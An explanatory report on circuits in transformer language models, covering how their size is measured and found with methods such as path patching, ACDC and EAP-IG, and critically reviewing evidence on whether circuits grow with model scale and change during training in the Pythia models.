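# Circuit size in language models: whether it grows with model scale, and why it changes during training

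## What a circuit is and how its size is counted

In neural network research, a circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one task. This report covers circuits in language models, which predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A language model has hundreds or thousands of internal components, but most of them matter little for a narrow task such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks run, have put much effort into finding the components that do matter and tracing how information passes between them.

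Researchers have only partly settled whether a larger model uses a larger circuit for the same task, and why a circuit can grow, shrink or swap components during training while the model keeps solving the task in the same way. Both answers depend on how researchers count a circuit's size, and they do so in several ways.

### The transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately.

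*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of transformers that circuit research has used since. Every attention head and every MLP block reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. At any point, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs are summed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and computes the tokens' probabilities from these logits.

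A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can pass information directly to a head in layer 9. The model is therefore a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later component that can read its output. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it.

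That number follows from the architecture. A head has three separate inputs: a query, the keys it is matched against at each position, and the values the head copies. In the last layer, each of a head's inputs can draw on 144 sources (the original token vectors and the outputs of 143 earlier components), so the head has 432 incoming edges. Doubling both the layers and the heads per layer gives the graph nearly sixteen times as many edges.

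A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a definition of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They add that it depends on the method by design, so a different way of drawing the graph, selecting edges or measuring performance may produce a different circuit.

### The best-known circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable as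 the wrong one.

To see which components produce that preference, one needs a second sentence, called the corrupted input, that has the same form but removes the preference. One version swaps the name in the second clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), which makes "John" the right answer. Hanna and colleagues instead used a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names.

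Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that record and so locate the first "John" by another route |
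| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | At the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and push its logit down |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Contribute little, until someone removes the name-movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here John. Together, the roles form a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The negative heads and backup heads in the table don't fit it well. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative heads may hedge against confident mistakes. They were surprised that removing all three name-movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over the copying.

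The count of 26 covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues confined their search to them and left the MLP blocks running. Removing any one MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. A circuit that had to include every necessary component would therefore be larger.

### Faithfulness and size

How does anyone know that a circuit does the work? The usual test is to run the model on the clean sentence while replacing the activation on every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted sentence. If the model still prefers "Mary", the information it needed must have passed through the circuit. Hanna and colleagues turn this into a score. Let b be the full model's logit difference on clean input, b′ its value on corrupted input, and m the value when only the circuit carries clean information. Then faithfulness is

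F(C) = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance.

Nothing so far fixes a size, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. A size appears once one sets a target t and asks for the smallest circuit that reaches it:

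n(t) = min |C| such that F(C) ≥ t

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) set t at 80 per cent and searched circuits of up to 5 per cent of a model's edges. Hanna and colleagues set t at 85 per cent. The size given by the formula depends on four choices made by the researcher as well as on the model.

A circuit's measured size depends most obviously on the unit counted. The IOI circuit contains 18 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads but about 3 per cent of its edges, based on the 1,041 edges that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its share is 1.1 per cent if each head is counted separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues do. Finer units make the range much wider. The five models in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell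 Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. When models differ in size, a circuit's count and its share can also move in opposite directions. If a circuit has twice as many edges in a model with sixteen times as many edges overall, its share falls to an eighth of what it was.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), proposed a common measure of size for circuits made of nodes, edges or output dimensions. A node counts as much as all its outgoing edges, and each of the d dimensions of its output counts as 1/d of that. Node-level circuits look large on this measure because every node adds all its outgoing edges, whether or not the task needs them.

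The threshold is a convention, and Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing one. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and compare methods by the whole curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps both the curve and the weighted count. A curve has an advantage for studying growth, because two models might need the same number of edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness but very different numbers to reach 95 per cent.

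The score also depends on the corrupted input. If the corruption swaps the names, the model's preference reverses and b′ is about −b, so by the formula above a circuit scores 0.8 once its logit difference reaches 60 per cent of the full model's. If the corruption uses a third name, b′ is near zero and the same score takes 80 per cent. The choice of replacement activation can also change which edges count as part of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the function of every part was known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with zeros removes that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the activation from another input keeps the information, because the positions are the same in both inputs,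 so the edge is left out.

Finally, nobody computes the minimum. A model with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 possible circuits, and every method examines only a tiny fraction of them. A published circuit size is therefore an upper bound on n(t), the size of the smallest circuit that one search found, and the bound may be loose. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits built from exact measurements of each edge quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits built from gradient estimates of the same logit difference stalled near 0.6. Some studies do not search for a minimum at all. Li and Subramani keep a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring units for each example, so they set the circuit size in advance.

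To compare the members of two circuits, A and B, researchers mostly use Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Its values are lower than intuition suggests. For example, two circuits of 20 heads that share 10 of them score 10/30, or 0.33. Growth alone also lowers the score, so a circuit that grows from 10 heads to 20 and keeps all the original heads scores only 0.5 against its earlier version. The score also depends on whether nodes or edges are compared. Between circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found node similarities of at least 0.25, while edge similarities were often between 0.05 and 0.15.

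### How researchers find a circuit

Wang and colleagues worked by hand, using a technique they called path patching. It measures how much one head (the sender) affects a later point in the model (the receiver) through their direct connection alone.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its saved value, except the sender, which gets its value from the unrelated-names run. The MLP blocks recompute as usual.
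3. Save the input that reaches the receiver in this run. Freezing the other heads has closed every detour through them, so any change in that input came straight from the sender.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, hand the receiver the saved input, let everything downstream recompute, and see how far the logit difference falls.

They started at the end of the model, with the final output as the receiver, and tried every head as a sender. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) caused large drops. They inspected what these heads attended to and wrote, and found that the heads copied names. Next they made the queries of those three heads the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing back from the values of the S-inhibition heads led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing back from the keys of the induction heads led to the previous-token heads.

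The result is a circuit with a role for every group of heads, which the automated methods do not provide. However, each new receiver requires another sweep over the heads, and a person has to interpret the results. Syed, Rager and Conmy observed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that manual work had not yet produced end-to-end circuits in larger models.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted value, and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence rises by less than a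 threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge. On another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The threshold τ limits the damage from a single removal but sets no target for the faithfulness of the finished circuit, so a size from ACDC at one value of τ is not directly comparable with n(0.8). ACDC also tends to miss the negative heads, and the order in which it visits edges can affect the result. Its main handicap is that it is slow, because every edge needs its own pass through the model over the whole set of test sentences. A bigger model has more edges, and each pass takes longer. Mueller and colleagues ran a similar method, exact patching of every edge, only on GPT-2 small and a model with half a billion parameters, because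 it took too long for the larger models in the benchmark.

Gradient methods get around this by estimating the effect of all edges at once. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from component u to component v. Let z be u's output on the clean sentence and z′ its output on the corrupted one, and let L be a loss that rises as performance falls. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

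(z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply every term for every edge. The weakness is that a gradient describes the slope at one point. If the loss is flat there and steep a little further on, an important edge gets a score near zero. In a four-layer model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the estimates and exact patching (an R² of 0.27).

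Hanna and colleagues partly fixed this with EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. They used five points in their experiments. The average can pick up a slope that is close to zero at one end but larger elsewhere on the line. A greedy search then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores, drops any component left without a connection to input or output, and measures the faithfulness of what remains with a real patching run. Tigges and colleagues repeat this in a binary search over circuit sizes to find the smallest circuit that passes 80 per cent faithfulness.

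The number of passes needed for scoring does not depend on the number of edges, though each pass takes more computation as that number grows. EAP-IG did best on average in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, and it makes a survey of many models and checkpoints feasible. Even so, Tigges and colleagues left models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit search because of the computation required. As a result, exact measurements come mostly from small models, while comparisons across scale rely on estimates.

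### Behaviour, algorithm and components

The backup heads show why it helps to distinguish a model's behaviour from its algorithm and its components. The behaviour is the output, in this case "Mary" over "John". The algorithm is the sequence of roles that produces the output, and the components are the heads and blocks that fill those roles. When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers, the behaviour hardly changed, and a different head took over copying the remaining name.

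Models can also produce the same behaviour with different algorithms. If every test sentence mentioned the indirect object first, a model could answer correctly by copying the first name, without detecting any repetition. Wang and colleagues used both orders. The same type of component can also play different roles. Induction heads are named for finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next, but in the IOI circuit their output serves as a pointer to the position of the first "John".

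So a change in circuit size, or a low Jaccard similarity between two checkpoints, doesn't show whether the model has changed its method. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. Steady accuracy doesn't show whether the method has changed either. To claim that an algorithm has persisted, researchers have to identify the roles of the circuit's parts at both checkpoints, and ACDC and EAP-IG don't provide these because they return unlabeled edges.

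### Small, finished models

Nearly all the detailed work on what each part of a circuit does concerns models like GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Wang and colleagues noted that the leading models of 2022 were already orders of magnitude larger. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than name-moving. Tigges and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine one snapshot at the end of training, whereas companies keep training or fine-tuning the models they deploy. If circuits change with size or with further training, a careful account of one small model may not apply to larger models or to later versions of the same model.

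Testing this requires a family of models that differ in little besides size, with copies saved during training. Most of this research uses Pythia, a set of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten from the first 512 training steps at doubling intervals, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. Every model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step and about 300 billion in total, so a given step number means the same amount of training text at every size. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit size correlates with model size in the Pythia family.

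## One survey of circuits across five model sizes and 300 billion training tokens

Tigges and colleagues found the correlation between circuit size and model size by surveying circuits at successive training checkpoints of the Pythia models. Earlier researchers had studied how mechanisms develop in toy models, in encoders (which read text but do not generate it), or over much shorter training runs, where components seemed to stay in place once they had formed. Nobody had followed whole circuits through the full training of text-generating models of this size.

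Tigges and colleagues concluded that a circuit found in a small, fully trained model can be informative about larger models and about models that train for longer. They base this on evidence that the algorithm persists while the circuit's size and components change. However, they measured circuit size on four tasks and checked the algorithm on only one.

### Tasks, models and search

The tasks had to be easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues chose ones that other researchers had already analysed elsewhere.

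| Task | Clean input | Corrupted input | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" replaces the second "John" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | Logit of "he" minus logit of "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | "01" replaces "32" | Probability of all years after 32 minus probability of the rest | 200 |
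| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "The key on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree minus probability of verbs that don't | 200 |

IOI and greater-than rely heavily on attention heads. The other two tasks depend mainly on MLP blocks, which Tigges and colleagues confirmed in Pythia too.

At each checkpoint, the researchers used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept 80 per cent of the model's performance while using at most 5 per cent of the model's edges. To compare models, they counted the nodes in each circuit, including both heads and MLP blocks. Other fast searches can find smaller circuits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* treats the search as an optimisation problem, and its circuits in GPT-2 had less than half the edges of earlier circuits that were equally faithful.

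Tigges and colleagues used different numbers of models for different questions. They measured behaviour in seven, with up to 12 billion parameters. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia has six sizes in that range, but their circuit plots show only five: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B and 2.8B. Their analysis of the IOI algorithm covers four, because Pythia-70M never learns the task.

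### Abilities appear on a similar schedule

All the models except Pythia-70M finished training with about the same performance on each task. Once a model began to learn a task, its score rarely fell much. Only Pythia-70M declined markedly, on subject-verb agreement late in training.

Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. Every model above 70 million parameters learned the gendered-pronoun task at roughly the same rate, and the same was true of greater-than above 160 million. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest had learning curves more like Pythia-160M's. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar limit in the Pythia developers' results on four harder question sets, including science exams and physical common sense.

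To find out what sets this schedule, they scored the heads in each circuit for four known behaviours. Two of these, induction and name-moving, appear in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to predict and lower those words' logits.

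In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads formed at about the same time. Name-movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. The heads therefore form at the right time to explain the abilities, all within the first 3 per cent of training. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how fast such heads can form might explain why the larger models learn no faster.

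In Pythia, the heads that suppress copying improve performance, unlike in the account of GPT-2 small, where they lower the logit of the correct name and hurt performance. Both names are already likely by the time these heads act in Pythia, and the heads lower the logit of the one that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

The similar schedules make the comparison of circuit sizes easier to interpret. Pythia-2.8B ends up no better at these tasks than Pythia-160M, so if its circuit has more nodes, better performance isn't the reason.

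### Larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues correlated model size with the mean number of nodes in each task's circuit. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia-70M's IOI circuit had the fewest nodes and Pythia-2.8B's had the most.

The survey's explanation is that a larger model has more heads doing the same job, not necessarily more specialised heads. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a small model might use two name-movers where a large one might use six. If this explanation is right, a bigger circuit is good news for anyone who hopes to learn from small models, because the list of roles stays short however many heads fill them.

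The node counts fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. A circuit might also grow because a larger model adds new roles, or because many heads each make a small contribution unrelated to the known roles. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to count the heads in each role at each model size. Tigges and colleagues instead summed the behaviour scores over all heads in the circuit and rescaled the total against the other checkpoints, so the curves show when name-moving appears in a model but not how many heads do it.

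The explanation also fits some tasks better than others. Subject-verb agreement has the same correlation as IOI, but it relies mainly on MLP blocks, and nobody has a comparable list of roles for those. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers poorly understand what MLP components do in general. Explaining this task by "more heads of the same kind" is therefore a guess based on IOI.

### What five models can establish

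Each correlation rests on one point per model. Averaging over many checkpoints makes each point steadier but doesn't add models, and with so few of them a high correlation can easily arise by chance. The usual test converts a correlation r between n pairs of values into a t statistic:

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

A correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level if t exceeds 3.18 with five models, or 2.78 with six, when the billion-parameter model is included. The table gives the results for both. The 95 per cent intervals use Fisher's transformation, under which artanh(r) is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). They are approximate because n is so small.

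| Task | r | t (five models) | p | 95% interval | t (six models) | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.90 | 3.58 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 4.13 | 0.01 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| IOI; subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 1.80 | 0.17 | −0.44 to 0.98 | 2.08 | 0.11 | −0.22 to 0.97 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.60 to 0.97 | 1.50 | 0.21 | −0.41 to 0.95 |

Only the greater-than correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, and only narrowly, with five models. It would not be significant after correcting for the four tasks tested, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The other three results are compatible with true correlations from moderately negative to nearly perfectly positive. All four correlations are positive, which is some evidence of a positive relationship. But they come from the same few models, each trained once, so a peculiarity of one model could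 shift several of them in the same direction.

Another problem with the IOI figure is that its lowest point is Pythia-70M, which does not learn the task. The search selects the smallest circuit that keeps 80 per cent of the model's performance, a target that means very little when that performance is close to zero. Leaving this model out would change the correlation, and the remaining four models would need an r of 0.95 to pass the test.

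Even a secure correlation would not show how fast circuits grow. A circuit that went from 20 nodes to 24 could have a correlation as high as one that went from 20 to 400. The form of the growth is also uncertain. If a circuit gained the same number of nodes with every doubling of the parameters, it would become a smaller and smaller part of the model, and its size would correlate at 0.92 with the parameter counts of these five models. If it always took up the same share of the model's heads and MLP blocks, the correlation would be 0.95. The correlations alone cannot separate these two cases, and Tigges and colleagues plot the node counts but publish no table of means.

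The five models vary in their number of attention heads (48, 144, 384, 384 and 1,024) as well as their number of parameters. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and layers, and the larger model gets its extra parameters from wider vectors. Comparing circuit sizes in these two would help show whether circuits grow with the number of parameters or the number of available heads, although it would be only one pair.

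### The search limit and the early checkpoints

Two features of the method could produce larger counts in larger models even if the circuits were the same size.

The search could return at most five per cent of a model's edges, and the number of edges varies widely across model sizes. Counting edges as Hanna and colleagues do, Pythia-70M has about 3,600, Pythia-160M about 32,000, the 410M and 1.4B models about 230,000 each, and Pythia-2.8B about 1.6 million. The limit was therefore about 180 edges in the smallest model and 80,000 in the largest.

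The search limit doesn't matter as long as the search reaches 80 per cent well below it. But if a task took 300 edges in every model, the smallest model could never reach the target, while the others would reach it easily. If the search returned its upper limit when it failed, the recorded size would reflect only the number of edges in the model. If failed searches were dropped, the smallest model's average would exclude its largest circuits. Either way, the correlation between circuit size and model size would rise. The limit may well matter in practice, since some gradient-based circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small stalled near a faithfulness of 0.6.

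The other feature is the average over checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. The name-movers have formed by 8 billion tokens, and 14 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come before that point. These make up 9 per cent of the total, which may seem too few to distort the average.

Whether including the early checkpoints in the mean is harmless depends on what the search returns when there is no circuit to find. In the worst case, the search would hit its limit at each of the first 14 checkpoints and return a circuit that touches every component, which is 54 heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-70M and 1,056 in Pythia-2.8B. If every circuit in every model then had exactly 40 nodes from the fifteenth checkpoint on, the mean would be about 41 nodes in the smallest model and 132 in the largest, although their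 real circuits were the same size. If the early searches returned very small circuits instead, every mean would be at most 9 per cent below 40 nodes, and the comparison would hardly change.

Neither problem shows that the reported growth is false, and both are simple to fix. Starting the average once the model can do the task would address the first, and reporting how often the search reached its limit would address the second. The plots of node counts over time also give some reassurance, because readers can look at the later checkpoints separately, and Tigges and colleagues describe the ordering by size from those plots as well as from the averages.

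### Heads leave the circuit and others take over

Circuit size also changed within a single model during training. Some circuits kept a steady size once they had formed, while others grew and shrank with no clear pattern, even though performance on the task stayed level.

The clearest examples of changing circuit membership come from Pythia-160M. Head 6 in layer 4, written (4,6), became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model did IOI without it for the remaining nine-tenths of training. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its role towards the end of training, at exactly the time (11,0) began to show more successor behaviour.

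Although the role persists, that handover must change some of its connections to the rest of the circuit. Head (11,0) is in the last layer of Pythia-160M, so it can influence almost nothing except the output. Head (5,9) has six layers above it and can also act through any of them.

Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, may help performance hold up when a head stops doing its job, but they leave the mechanism to later work. They also found that successor behaviour in the greater-than circuits eventually declined overall while performance didn't. They suggest that fewer heads might be doing the job, each with a larger effect on the output. If so, a circuit can shrink without performing worse.

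Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to track changes in circuits' overall membership. The similarity between each checkpoint's nodes and those of the final circuit fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next but rose over training. A weighted version of the measure, applied to edges, rose more smoothly and stayed high at the end. They conclude that the circuit keeps swapping components while slowly drifting towards its final form. Some large changes came late in training.

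The upward trend is weaker evidence that the circuit is settling than it appears, because any circuit that changes gradually will resemble its final version more closely near the end of training, even if the changes are random and would have continued with more training. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is a better test of whether change slows down. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit membership tends to stabilise after the ability has formed, and that it is steadier in larger models.

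Part of that extra stability could come from how similarity is calculated. Replacing one node gives a 10-node circuit a similarity of 9/11 (0.82) to its earlier version, and a 100-node circuit a similarity of 99/101 (0.98). If two models' circuits lost the same number of heads per thousand steps, the larger circuit would therefore look more stable. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna and colleagues found that overlap between circuits does not always imply faithfulness, since a few missing edges can matter more than many shared ones.

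### Three ratios for the IOI algorithm

If heads keep entering and leaving the circuit, the model's algorithm might be changing too. Tigges and colleagues tested this on IOI by working out the algorithm in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measuring how much of the computation went through heads with the same roles at earlier checkpoints and in larger models.

The algorithm resembles the one in GPT-2 small. It runs from induction heads through S-inhibition heads to name-movers. Copy-suppression heads also act directly on the output but do not depend on the S-inhibition heads.

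For each of the three stages they used path patching to measure the effect e of every head h on the next part of the circuit. Each ratio is the share of the total effect that comes from K, the heads with a known role at that stage:

R = Σ |eₕ| over heads in K / Σ |eₕ| over all heads

The stages differ in where the effect ends and in how a head qualifies for K.

1. **Output.** The effect is on the final logit difference. A head qualifies as a name-mover if its copy score is above 10 per cent. The copy score is the share of test names that the head would place among the model's top five predictions if it attended only to that name. A head qualifies as a copy-suppression head if copy suppression alone accounts for more than 10 per cent of what the head does to the model's predictions.
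2. **Steering.** The effect is on the name-movers. A head qualifies as an S-inhibition head if removing its signal lowers the logit difference through the name-movers, makes them attend less to the correct name and makes them attend more to the repeated one.
3. **Detection.** The effect is on the S-inhibition heads. A head qualifies if its induction score or duplicate-token score is above average. Tigges and colleagues also inspected these heads by hand.

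They calculated the ratios at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints in the three larger models. The output ratio stayed above 70 per cent, and the others were mostly above 50 per cent. No ratio shifted dramatically in any model when heads changed roles. This is the survey's best evidence that a model can keep the same algorithm through such changes. It is much stronger evidence than steady accuracy, because a switch to an unrelated method should have lowered the ratios.

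Tigges and colleagues rebuilt the list K at each checkpoint. With a fixed list, they would have recorded a failure as soon as head (4,6) stopped moving names, even if another head had taken over. But because K was rebuilt, the ratios cannot show whether heads were replaced or their number grew. For example, three strong name-movers can give the same output ratio as six weaker ones. The ratios therefore support the claim that the roles persist, but they don't show how many heads fill each role.

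The detection ratio would also miss some changes of method. It pools induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which find the repeated name by different routes, so it could stay level even if a model moved from one route to the other during training. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M does not use duplicate-token heads for IOI. Tigges and colleagues regard this as a small difference within a broadly similar picture. That seems fair if the algorithm is described as "find the repeated name and output the other one", but anyone who used the 160M circuit as a guide to the 2.8B model would miss a type of component.

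A ratio just above 50 per cent also means that heads with no identified role account for nearly half of the effect at that stage. What those heads do could change a good deal without changing the ratio. A fair number of heads in any model will have an above-average induction score, so even heads picked without regard to IOI would account for some of the effect, and the baseline should be above zero. The ratios would be easier to judge alongside the figure for a random set of heads of the same size. They also leave out the MLP blocks, since both sums cover only attention heads.

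Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but argue that because they applied the same ones everywhere, a change in the algorithm would still have changed the ratios. This argument is stronger for comparisons over time within one model than for those between models, where an "above-average" score may mean something different among 1,024 heads than among 144.

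### One algorithm, one model family

The survey reports these ratios only for IOI. For greater-than, it tracks the rise and fall of successor and induction heads, but does not measure whether the chain from input to output stays the same. The two MLP-based tasks have no such analysis. The claim that the algorithm stays fixed while circuit size changes during training therefore has direct support on only one of the four tasks. On the other three, the algorithm could change along with circuit size, and the only evidence against this is that performance stays steady.

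Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models cannot do and which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. IOI is close to the most favourable case, since there are a limited number of ways to find a name that occurs once. They also cannot be sure that a circuit that keeps 80 per cent of performance contains everything relevant. The main test of completeness compares the circuit with the model under many ablations, and they describe it as complex, computationally demanding and seldom used.

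Tigges and colleagues studied models only up to the end of pre-training, whereas most people who adapt an open model fine-tune it. They cite small-scale work suggesting that fine-tuning leaves mechanisms in place, but they did not test this. Finally, all the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set-up, so the survey cannot show whether its findings hold for other language models. Few other families offered saved checkpoints at a range of sizes. They left out OLMo, another open family, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

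## Counts of circuit components in small and large models

Tigges and colleagues found larger circuits in larger Pythia models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. In other researchers' counts, the number of heads behind a task sometimes rises with model size, sometimes stays at three or four, and sometimes depends more on the model family than on size. Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things.

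### Sufficiency, removal and role counts

A sufficiency count is the number of components a model needs intact to do a task when everything else is corrupted. Circuit searches such as ACDC and EAP-IG estimate this number. A removal count is the number of components a researcher has to take out of an otherwise intact model before it fails at the task. A role count is the number of components that show a particular behaviour, such as attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, whether or not the model needs them.

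A made-up example shows how these counts can diverge. Suppose an algorithm has three roles, which a small model fills with two, four and four heads. Heads in the same role are equally strong, and performance is the product of the shares of each role that still work. Keeping 80 per cent of performance takes all ten heads, because losing even one head from a group of four leaves 75 per cent. Destroying at least 80 per cent takes only two removals, because performance falls to zero when both heads in the smallest role are removed. If a larger model uses two, twelve and twelve heads, the sufficiency count rises from 10 to 24, but the removal count is still 2. The number of heads per role stays at 2 in the smallest role and triples in the other two.

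In real circuits, redundancy such as the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small can raise the removal count above the number of heads that normally perform the task.

### Induction heads in five models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) counts induction heads using test sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a token A precedes a token B, and the last token is a second A, so the right continuation is B. For every head, Xu measured attention from the final A to the earlier B and divided it by the level for other positions. A head counts as an induction head if this ratio is at least 50. At a ratio of 50, a head puts roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention on B. Xu then removed these heads together to check that the model needed them.

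| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 2.1–4.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that induction circuits grow more slowly than the number of heads. The table is weak evidence for that, because the models with the most parameters do not have the most heads, and Pythia-1B has the fewest. Pythia-410M has three times as many heads as Pythia-1B and nearly four times as many induction heads, so the two Pythia models fit proportional growth about as well as any other pattern. The lower shares of induction heads come from OLMo and OLMoE, which also differ from Pythia in training data and design. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about a billion of its seven billion parameters for any one token.

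The counts also depend on the cut-off. At a ratio of 50, Pythia-1B has three induction heads, and removing them cuts accuracy by 94 per cent. At 30 it has six, and at 10 it has eleven. Removing all eleven brings accuracy to zero. The count for Pythia-1B could therefore be 3 or 11, and the table gives 11 for Pythia-410M at the stricter cut-off. OLMo 1B needs only two heads, both with ratios above 100, and removing more has almost no further effect.

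Assigning each head only to its strongest behaviour gives yet another trend, in which induction heads become rarer with scale. Among the 30 heads that Xu ranked as most specialised, five are induction heads in GPT-2, two in Pythia-160M and one in Pythia-410M. This method can miss induction in the larger models, where many heads do two things. Head (11,14) in Pythia-410M attends mainly to the first token of the text, yet removing it alone halves performance on induction. Pythia-410M has more induction heads than GPT-2, but they are weaker, with a highest ratio of 203 compared with 681 in GPT-2.

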